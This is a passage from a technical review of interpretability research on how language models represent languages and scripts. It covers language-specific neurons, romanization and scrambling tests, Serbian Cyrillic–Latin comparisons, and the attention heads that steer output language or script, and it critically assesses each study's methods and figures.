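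| Hindi words in random order | Still fires, unless it depends on grammar | Still fires | Still fires |
| French noun after a Spanish opening | Response to the noun depends on the opening | Same response as to the noun alone | Same response as to the noun alone |

Changing a text's script always changes its tokens too, so it cannot show which of the two a neuron responds to. Changes that alter the tokens but keep the alphabet, such as removing accents, can help separate them. Scrambled Hindi is still easily recognizable as Hindi, so scrambling is a weaker test than it seems.

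### Rewriting a language in Latin letters

The largest test of script is *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, which Verma and colleagues published in April 2026. They studied two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the same sentences in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. An automatic converter produced two romanized versions of the text, one with accents and similar marks and one without. They ran LAPE separately on the original text and each romanized version to select neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, then compared the selected sets.

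The Jaccard overlap between a language's original and romanized sets was usually below 0.3. It was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Two sets of equal size with these overlaps would share 20% and 40% of their neurons, respectively. Two random sets, each with 1% of a model's neurons, would have an overlap of only 0.005. The paper's abstract calls the sets "near-disjoint", which fits the smaller model much better than the larger one.

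Overlap stayed low well beyond the first layers. Among neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, it peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, and among SAE features it was low throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer alone does not explain the separation. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a neuron in a middle layer can still respond to the token the model has just read, so we can't tell from a neuron's depth whether script or tokens matter. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two scripts of Hindi and Arabic become easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers.

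Comparing the two romanized versions gives better evidence. They have the same language, words and alphabet, and differ only in marks such as the line over *ā*. Yet their neuron sets overlapped only slightly more than those of the original and romanized versions did. A change of tokens can explain this, because a tokenizer treats *ā* and *a* as different characters, but a change of writing system cannot. This result therefore suggests that the neurons respond to tokens, although the paper's title emphasises script.

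### How far to trust the romanization result

Verma and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the romanized sets and the English set, and concluded that romanized text is represented separately from both its native form and English. But the Jaccard overlap with English would be low almost regardless of how romanized text is represented, because English has so few LAPE neurons. With the 61 English and 781 Hindi neurons that Gurgurov's group counted in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap would be only 0.08 even if every English neuron were also a romanized Hindi neuron.

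Another problem is that the languages LAPE compares with Hindi were romanized too. A neuron that fires on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script could still drop out of the Hindi set if romanized Marathi, Bengali and Urdu also activated it. The Spanish results could be used to estimate the size of this effect, because romanization leaves Spanish text almost unchanged. The paper reports higher overlap for Spanish than for other languages but does not use the Spanish figure to correct the others.

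The romanized text was also artificial. A letter-by-letter converter turns the Hindi word for "book", किताब, into *kitāba*, whereas Hindi speakers usually type *kitab* or *kitaab*. If a model has rarely seen such spellings, it may not recognise the language at all. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference:

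| Language | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, original | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

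These scores show that the larger models understand romanized Russian and Bulgarian and partly understand romanized Hindi, but they clearly understood little of the romanized Japanese and Korean. The paper takes the scores as proof that the models understand romanized text in general. Russian is the most informative case because the models translated romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, and the paper reports that the low overlap persists. This is good evidence that the response of many "Russian neurons" depends on how the Russian is written.

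The Persian-only model in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* gives similar evidence. LAPE selected many neurons for Japanese, a moderate number for Hindi and Russian, and few or none for four languages that use the Latin alphabet, although the model never learned any of these languages. The number of selected neurons thus varied largely by script.

### Scrambling the words

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence and selected the units again. The overlap with the original sets was about 0.60, so roughly 75% of the units stayed the same. Firing rates and entropies barely changed.

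The scrambling result rules out the idea that most of these units detect grammar through word order, but it does not separate language from tokens, since scrambling preserves both. About a quarter of the selected units change even when a text keeps all its words, so the figures for romanized text should be compared with a baseline of 0.60 rather than 1.

For SAE features, overlap often exceeded 0.7 in Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages, and was somewhat lower in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. One explanation is that a single Thai token is enough to identify Thai, while telling Spanish from Portuguese often takes several words in sequence. But Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and the paper does not say how it divided their sentences. If it split them at spaces, scrambling would have left them almost intact. Korean and Russian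 use spaces, so this splitting method could explain only part of the pattern.

### What the script-independent units carry

Some units were selected for a language in both scripts. To find out whether these carry more general information about languages, Verma and colleagues used lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and sound system. For each neuron *n* and property *f*, they fitted a line across languages *k*:

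$$y_f^{(k)} = \beta_{n,f}\, x_n^{(k)} + \epsilon^{(k)}$$

Here $y_f^{(k)}$ is the value of the property in language *k* and $x_n^{(k)}$ is the neuron's mean activation on that language. The score, *R*², measures how well the line predicts the property in languages left out of the fit.

Neurons selected in both scripts had the highest scores for language family, syntax and sounds, although the differences between groups were small in Gemma-2-2B. Information about language family was available from the early layers, while information about sounds appeared mainly in the deepest layers.

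The scores are probably too high because each takes the best of many properties over a small number of languages. Comparisons between groups are safer because the same bias affects every group. Units that survived scrambling had also been selected twice, yet they scored no higher than the rest, so the result probably does not arise just because selecting twice favours the most selective units. A minority of LAPE's units therefore seem to track something about a language that does not depend on its script.

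### Changing the neurons' activations

To test which neurons matter for generation, Verma and colleagues changed their activations on 100 sentences per language. They divided the neurons for Hindi and English into those selected only with the original text and those selected with both versions. In each group, they replaced the activations on one language with averages from the other. The table shows perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it:

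| Text and neurons changed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, original script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, original text only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, both versions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The small Llama model's output shows that it had stopped writing Hindi and was continuing in fluent English. English is easier for the model to predict, so it gives each English token a higher probability, and perplexity falls. The ratio of 0.31 therefore doesn't show that the model became three times better at Hindi.

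This explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text the model wrote. On a fixed Hindi text, a model that had switched to English would give the correct tokens lower probabilities, and the ratio would be above 1. The paper does not make clear which text was scored. It attributes the opposite result in Llama-3-8B, a ratio of 7.74, to switches into other languages such as Bengali. The ratio is a poor measure of damage if a change of language can move it in either direction.

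The ratios and absolute changes in perplexity together imply that Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English before any intervention. That is far too high for a model that writes fluent English, so the measurement was probably flawed, and the model's outputs are better evidence than the ratios.

The English rows mean something different from the Hindi rows because romanization does not change English text. A neuron can leave the English set only because the other languages are now written in Latin letters. Many of the "original text only" neurons may therefore respond to Latin letters in general, and count as English neurons only while most other languages in the study use different scripts.

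For the scrambling test, the researchers removed neurons by setting them to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the Hindi neurons that survived scrambling multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for those that did not survive and 1.06 for a random set. In Llama-3-8B, the factors were 4.35, 0.86 and 1.02. Effects on English, French and Chinese were much smaller in both models. The Gemma results are hard to use because removing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anywhere from 0.15 to 3.15.

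According to the paper's abstract, these experiments indicate that generation depends most on units unaffected by changes in surface form. The scrambling results fit this conclusion. In the romanization test, however, the neurons tied to one script usually had the larger effect, and according to the paper's appendix, script-related neurons matter most.

Group size could explain both results. An overlap of 0.60 means the neurons still selected after scrambling outnumber those no longer selected by about three to one. An overlap of 0.11 means the neurons tied to the original script outnumber those selected in both scripts by about four to one. In both tests the larger group tended to have a larger effect, as one would expect if the neurons were equally important. Comparing groups of the same size would show whether either kind of neuron matters more.

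Ablating the Hindi neurons that survived scrambling made Llama-3.2-1B change script in the middle of words. It wrote the Hindi word for "tenants", किरायेदारों, as किरायedarों, and began the English word "criminal" with a Devanagari letter. Gemma-2-2B made similar errors, including in Chinese, where it wrote the end of "Stanford" in Latin letters. Ablating random neurons did not cause these errors. In the "tenants" example, the model produced the right word with roughly the right sounds but in mixed scripts, which suggests that some of these neurons help keep the script consistent.

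### One language with two alphabets

Serbian avoids the problem of artificial romanization, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other without changing the words. In March 2026, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the SAE features that Serbian sentences activate in five Gemma 3 models. The study used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Averaged over all models, the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The difference grew with model size:

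| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Serbian paraphrases, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

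Karne emphasises that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. This holds in models with 4 billion parameters or more, but in the smallest model changing the script alters the features more than paraphrasing does.

The unrelated sentences are better evidence of language-specific features, because they have no meaning in common. In the 27-billion-parameter model, two unrelated Serbian sentences share as many features when they are in different scripts as when they are in the same script, and more than either shares with an English sentence. Some features therefore seem to respond to Serbian in both alphabets. In the smallest model, sharing a script still makes a clear difference to how many features the sentences share.

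Karne recorded features only at the last token, which is a serious limitation. In an ordinary sentence, that token is a full stop, which is the same in both scripts. A feature for Cyrillic letters might be active throughout the sentence but inactive at the full stop, so the analysis would miss it. The identical final token also raises the overlap between all pairs, including unrelated ones.

In June 2026, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, followed this up with 300 professionally translated sentences and paraphrases checked by native speakers. These are the average overlaps across the layers of Gemma 3 27B:

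| What differs | Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing the language altered the features more than changing the script did, even though Serbian and Russian are closely related. The overlap between scripts dropped sharply near the output, where language-specific neurons are usually most common. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, though its overlap between scripts was lower, at 0.48.

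The follow-up again used only the last token. Karne checked this choice by averaging over all tokens, and the order of the four kinds of change stayed the same. But the averages varied erratically from layer to layer and were not clearly distinct from the baselines, so the check only partly supports using the last token.

### Labels that fail in one script

The follow-up also tested the short descriptions that language models write for SAE features, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose label described content. If such a feature tracks the content, it should also be active on the Serbian versions. The table shows how often the features were inactive:

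| Layer of 62 | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase, and they missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text. The difference between languages is somewhat exaggerated because the features were chosen for their response to English and Russian. The difference between scripts does not have this problem, and meaning cannot explain it because the Cyrillic and Latin versions contain the same words.

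Karne suggests that features work less well on forms that are rare in training data, which is plausible but untested. Serbian makes up about 0.2% to 0.27% of web pages in a large public crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian. By one estimate, roughly 70% of Serbian web text is in Latin script and 30% is in Cyrillic.

In a manual check of 60 misses, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the others, the label probably described only some of what activates the feature, so these misses do not show that the feature failed to detect its concept. Even so, script has a measurable effect on features that otherwise respond to meaning across languages.

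### Why the romanization and Serbian results differ

The two lines of research can both be right because they count different things. Verma and colleagues select the units that best separate languages, then compare scripts. Karne counts every active feature, most of which probably concern the content of the sentence.

Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 22 features when written in Latin script and 22 when written in Cyrillic. Nineteen respond to its meaning and are the same in both sets, while the other three in each set respond only to that script's letters. The two sets share 19 of 25 distinct features, an overlap of 0.76. A method that selects features for their preference for one language would discard the 19 shared features and keep the three from each script, so the overlap would be zero.

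The studies also differ in other ways that make their results diverge. Romanized Hindi from a converter is unusual text, while Serbian is natural in both scripts. LAPE uses every token, including the letters that differ between scripts, while Karne used only the last token. A direct comparison would apply LAPE to natural Serbian text in both scripts, keeping the other languages unchanged. If the model has neurons for Serbian as a language, LAPE should select many of the same neurons both times.

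### A foreign word in a sentence

The remaining test is whether a unit responds only to the current token or also to the words before it. For each language, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They measured language-specific SAE features on the noun, with and without the rest of the sentence.

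The Spanish features were nearly inactive on a French or Korean noun by itself. When the noun followed a Spanish opening, they became more active, though not as active as on a Spanish noun, and the noun's own French or Korean features became less active. Both changes were larger in the deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The pattern was similar with Japanese and Thai openings, and in all three models tested.

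The noun is the same in both cases, so these features cannot depend only on the current token and must use information from the surrounding text. Script does not explain the Spanish features either. Deng and colleagues had selected them for responding more to Spanish than to nine other languages, and those nine include French, Portuguese and English, which also use the Latin script.

That information could still come from tokens. A feature that tracks only how many recent tokens were typical of Spanish would produce the same result. Arora and colleagues list neurons that separate Arabic prompts from others, and one of these, in the last layer, is active after Arabic tokens, according to its automatic description. French nouns may also change more than Korean ones because many look like Spanish words, which makes the noun's language less certain.

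The comparison also has a weakness, because a noun on its own differs from a noun in a sentence in more than language. A better control would put the same French noun after a French opening and after an opening in a third language. If the French features stay active after the French opening but become less active after openings in the other two languages, then the language of the context matters, not just the presence of a sentence. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, with only five sentences per language.

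There is less evidence about neurons than about features. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with words from another language, and concluded that the original language influenced neuron activity more than the added language did. At 25%, three quarters of the words are still in the original language, so a neuron that responded only to tokens would give the same result. The study also compared activity over whole texts, not on the replaced words. Repeating Deng's test with LAPE neurons would show whether they also respond to the language of the surrounding sentence.

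## Is the output language chosen by these neurons or elsewhere in the model?

Neurons alone cannot determine the output language. A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, so only attention can carry an instruction such as "Reply in German" from the start of a long prompt to the position where the reply begins. Each attention block contains several heads, which select earlier tokens and add information from them to the current token's residual stream. Recent experiments suggest that a few heads pass on much of the information about which language or script to write in. Language-specific neurons could act before these heads, after them, or both.

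### Deciding, carrying out and registering

Suppose a model is given an English question and an instruction to answer in German. A component that responds to German could select the output language by turning the instruction into a signal that the rest of the model uses. It could instead raise the probability of German tokens once that signal is present. Or it could only detect that the text is German, without affecting what comes next.

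To tell these roles apart, researchers can copy a component's activity from a run in which the model answers in French, or remove the component:

| Role | Copy its activity from a French answer | Remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | The answer switches to French, and the components that promote French tokens become active | The model falls back on some default language |
| Carries out | The answer switches to French, but the signal for German is still present earlier in the model | The signal for German is intact, but the model writes German badly or not at all |
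| Registers | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If steering these neurons switches a model's output to French, that alone does not show whether the neurons choose the language or carry out a choice made elsewhere in the model, because either would produce the switch. To tell which, researchers also have to record what happens in the rest of the model.

To test which components set the output language, researchers should use a prompt in a different language from the answer. If both are in German, a component that follows the language of the prompt looks the same as one that sets the language of the answer. The clearest evidence comes from before the model writes its first word, because after a few German words it can continue in German just by following its own text. A component that normally sets the language can also look irrelevant when researchers remove it, if another component takes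 over.

### Tracing the path to an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks with features that are easier to interpret than neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each feature can write to its own layer and to every later one:

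$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ approximates the output of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell'$. An attribution graph built from this network estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

The three graphs were very similar. In each, features that respond in many languages represented "small" and the request for an opposite, and these led to features for "large". Other features, in the first few layers, tracked the language. Some responded to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these early features with those for another language, Claude gave the right answer in the new language.

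By the test above, the early features do more than register the language. But each prompt was in the same language as its answer, so the experiment does not show what these features do when the prompt is in French and the answer should be a Chinese word. They may detect the language of the text, while a later component determines whether the output is in that language.

The shared "large" features had stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. The French and Chinese words relied more on features for saying a word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features worked mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed the English answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default output.

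In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The team also examined Llama-3.2-1B.

In the final layers, a few features per language were active on 50% to 100% of that language's tokens. Most of the exceptions came at the start of a text, where it may not yet be clear whether the text is in French, English or German. The attribution graphs connected these late features directly to early features and to the token embeddings. This suggests that the late features depend on language information already present near the input, rather than recomputing it.

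Harrasse and colleagues tested the late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, at the values they took on a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens, but getting it to first place usually required changing more features or trying several strengths. The paper's conclusion that such interventions "reliably shift" the output language is therefore too strong. The late features seem to be only part of what carries out the decision.

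The direct connection from early to late layers may also be less direct than it appears in the graph. A cross-layer feature may write to every later layer, so one link can stand for a chain of neurons in the layers between. Harrasse and colleagues did not consistently find early features like Claude's quotation-mark features, and their early features often responded to single tokens.

### Many neurons, but no single switch

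Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary neurons. They used AUROC to measure how well each neuron separated the prompts in one language from the rest. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt in that language gets a higher value than a random prompt in another language. Scores of 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, with all prompts in that language getting higher values than the rest at 1 and lower values at 0.

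Hundreds of neurons scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for some language, and many scored exactly 1. With six prompts per language and 54 in total, a neuron with random values would have about a 1 in 26 million chance of scoring 1 for a given language, so almost none of these scores are due to chance. However, some of the neurons respond only to a word that appears in every prompt in that language.

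The study found no single neuron that controls the output language. This conclusion seems to rest on attribution scores and automatic descriptions, not on forcing each neuron on or off. It is still informative because the same method did find a neuron with a large effect on another task. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, changing that one neuron made it name the state instead in most cases.

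Contributions also varied greatly between languages. One neuron in the last layer supplied 24% of the attributed score on average for Hindi prompts and almost none for others. The largest positive contribution from any neuron listed for Chinese was 3%. The Hindi neuron is a good candidate for carrying out a decision to write Hindi, and switching it off would be an easy way to test this.

The search could have missed neurons that choose the output language, because it traced contributions to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. A neuron can raise that score without affecting the choice between languages. Tracing the difference between the scores of two answers, such as French *petit* and English "small", would be a better way to find the neurons that make the choice.

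A larger limitation of all three circuit-tracing studies is that they hold attention patterns fixed, so they can trace information through a head but cannot explain why the head attends to one token and not another. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from their French graph, where the request for an opposite seems to affect the answer by changing where heads attend. If a model chooses its output language in the same way, these methods would miss that step.

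### Attention heads for the target language

Translation is a better test because the input and output languages differ. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence, without naming the task or either language. They also made a corrupted version of each prompt in which the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages. From these examples, the model could still infer that the task was translation, but not the target language.

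To find the heads that carry the missing information, they ran the model on the corrupted prompt and replaced one head's activation with its average on intact prompts. The head's importance is the change in the log-probability of the correct next token *y*:

$$\Delta = \ln p(y \mid \text{corrupted, head replaced}) - \ln p(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

Five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. A second kind of corrupted prompt, with unrelated sentences in the right language, identified the heads that preserve meaning, which were mostly different from the first set. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads of each kind had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13.

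Lasnier and colleagues then gave the model only the sentence to translate, with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs of the top 1% of each kind of head. Translation quality was close to what the model achieved with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one kind of head gave poor results.

They also removed the top 1% of language heads while the prompt named both the source and target languages. Gemma could then no longer translate from English into the requested language, and it mixed several languages within one sentence. When it translated into English, its output stayed in English, but the quality fell. Removing random heads did not have these effects.

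This is the best evidence so far for components close to where the model chooses the output language. The heads follow the output language, not the input language. The researchers found them using example translations, but they were also necessary when the model received a written instruction, so they seem to lie on a path shared by both kinds of prompt. The two most important language heads in Gemma 3 4B stayed the same when the researchers analyzed only the position before the first translated word.

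The heads may also help carry out the decision. When Lasnier and colleagues converted the output of the top language heads into tokens, the French head gave "French", *à*, *pour* and "Quebec", and the Swahili head gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The model would use *à* and *pour* when writing French, while the other tokens are names associated with French or Swahili. A head's output thus seems both to signal the language in general and to make its tokens more likely directly.

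Attention heads can also be *language-specific*. *Focusing on Language* (2025) selected the 2% of heads most important for each language, leaving out those that matter for all languages. Switching them off raised perplexity on Wikipedia text. This shows that the model needs these heads to process the language, but it doesn't show that they choose the output language, because the text already makes the language obvious.

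*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the same heads carried language information for French, German, Italian and Spanish. It compared contexts in each of these languages with English contexts and measured the effect on a continuation in the non-English language. The context and continuation were in the same language, so these heads could be following the language of the text so far rather than choosing the output language. The result still supports the finding that one set of heads serves several languages, at least for four European languages with the same alphabet.

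If that is right, heads and neurons represent the output language differently. A shared head can send a different signal for each language, while a language-specific neuron responds mainly to one or a few languages.

### Romanized words inside the model

Many languages also require a choice of script. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens in *RomanLens* to watch models produce words in non-Latin scripts. When LLaMA-2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, fragments of *darwaza*, the romanized form of the Hindi word, appeared in layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari letters did. They call this latent romanization. The fragments resemble the English words that appear in the middle layers, but they belong to the target language.

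A layer counted as romanized when a matching token had a probability above 0.1. The effect appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese, the seventh language measured. At the first token of a word, romanized forms appeared at most about 1% of the time in most languages, compared with up to 20% at the last token.

Given that difference, romanization is unlikely to be a necessary step in choosing the script. The model has to choose Devanagari at the first token, where romanized forms are rarest. Saji and colleagues suggest that the first token involves harder decisions, while by the last token the model has determined the word early enough for its romanized form to appear.

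*The Latin Substrate* extended the test to transliteration, in which the model rewrites a word in another script. When LLaMA-2 13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the lens showed *ka*, *adu* and *va*, pieces of the romanized word *kaduva*. Across about 130 Malayalam words and five target scripts, the paper found romanized forms in the late layers of five models, more often than in translation.

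The researchers treat this as evidence of what the lens can decode, not of a cause. Their caution is justified for the same reason it was with the English words in the middle layers. Some tokenizers split a Devanagari letter into several meaningless pieces, so a vector that represents a sound may be closest to a Latin token even if the model doesn't use Latin spelling as a step. A better test would be to block the romanized forms and check whether the model can still write the word.

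### One direction that changes the script

*The Latin Substrate* also tested interventions. The researchers used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic to build a DiffMean vector for each layer, pointing from the original script to the romanized version and scaled to length 1.

Adding this vector at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model answer Devanagari questions in romanized Hindi, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Moderate strengths worked well in both directions, but switching into the native script was more reliable and worked at lower strengths.

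An average of the Hindi and Arabic vectors also worked on other languages. It usually turned text in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and East Asian scripts into Latin letters. Reversing it sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. The vector seems to distinguish Latin from non-Latin writing, with other information determining which non-Latin script appears.

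### Five heads that change the script

To locate the source of the script signal, the researchers copied the activation of one attention head at a time between runs on the native and romanized versions of 50 sentences. They measured the effect on the script margin:

$$m = \ln \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{native}}} e^{z_t} - \ln \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{Latin}}} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token *t* before conversion to a probability. One sum covers tokens that begin with native-script characters, and the other covers tokens that begin with Latin characters. Raising *m* by 1 multiplies the odds of a native-script token by about 2.7.

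In Llama-3.1-8B, copying from native-script runs into Latin-script runs had a large effect for only a few attention heads. The five heads with the largest effects were in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30 (two in layer 30), with layers numbered from 0 to 31. Copying in the other direction had much smaller effects, and no head stood out.

The researchers then copied the five heads' activations while the model wrote replies to 70 held-out Hindi prompts:

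| Intervention on the five heads | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Copy at the first generated token only | 36% | 4% |
| Copy at every token | 100% | 77% |

Five random heads never changed the script, and the top two or three heads alone usually didn't either. Using ten heads narrowed the gap between the two directions.

The paper concludes that the heads act throughout the reply rather than at a single decision point. This fits the first row, but in some failed cases the first token may not have changed. Copying activations at every token is also a strong intervention. If the activations at each step come from the same step of a native-script reply, the two heads in layer 30 could carry over some of that reply's next words.

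Removing the heads had a much smaller effect. Setting the top ten to zero changed 20% of Devanagari replies to Latin script, and no Latin replies to Devanagari. The other 80% stayed in Devanagari, so although the heads are sufficient to change the script, the model can usually maintain it without them.

Heads selected on Hindi or Arabic also worked for most of the five other languages tested: Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The activations came from each language's own text, so the role of the heads transfers rather than a fixed signal. The test used only ten questions per language, and switching to Latin script was again less reliable. In a separate Thai example, the reply stayed in Thai script. Results were weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, possibly because the job is spread over more heads.

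The paper explains the asymmetry by describing Latin script as the model's default, which needs no dedicated mechanism. Vocabulary could also contribute, because one head can raise the probability of a small set of Devanagari tokens by pushing in one direction, whereas Latin tokens are much more numerous and varied. Studying a model trained mainly on Hindi or Russian would help separate these explanations.

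The heads may not control script alone. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered a Marathi question written in Devanagari in Marathi. After the intervention, it answered in Hindi in Latin letters, using the verb *rehta tha* where Marathi would have something like *rahat hota*. The opposite intervention turned a romanized Hindi reply into Marathi in Devanagari. The copied activations could carry information about the language, or the model could default to Hindi when writing in Latin letters because romanized Hindi is more common online than romanized Marathi. Testing this would require prompts that vary language and script independently, such as an English request for Marathi in Latin letters.

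### Are neurons part of a routing circuit?

These results suggest that early neurons and other components register the language of the text and any instruction about it, that attention heads bring this information to the position where the next token will appear, and that late neurons then raise the probability of suitable tokens. If the signal is weak or missing, the model tends towards English or Latin script.

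The evidence for the middle step is fairly strong, since small sets of attention heads have large effects in several models. Head ablations and both transcoder studies also give fairly consistent evidence for a default. A default would help explain why many neurons that distinguish English are quiet on English and active on other languages.

The account is weakest on where language-specific neurons fit in. *The Latin Substrate* explicitly leaves open the possibility that neurons, including those selected by Tang's and Gurgurov's groups, compute the signals that the script heads then use. The reverse is also possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, language-specific neurons are most common around the 29th layer, after three of the five heads, so many of them could respond to those heads' output. Transcoder features don't settle the order either, because each one can combine the outputs of many neurons.

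A complete account would have to trace heads and neurons together in one model. Four experiments would do most of the work:

- *Neurons before the heads.* Replace the activations of early language-specific neurons and measure whether the output of the language heads changes. If it does not, the heads get their information elsewhere.
- *Neurons after the heads.* Copy the heads' activations from a French run into a German one, but hold the late neurons at their German values. Suppose that copying the heads alone raises the log-odds of French by 6, and by only 1.5 with the neurons held. About three quarters of the effect then passes through those neurons.
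- *Attention.* Change which tokens the heads attend to while leaving the content of those tokens alone. This would show how a model picks out "Reply in German" from a prompt that mentions several languages.
- *Ordinary mistakes.* Record the same components just before a model answers in the wrong language without any intervention. If the heads already signal the wrong language, the decision has failed. If they signal the right one and the late neurons do not respond, the model has failed to carry it out.
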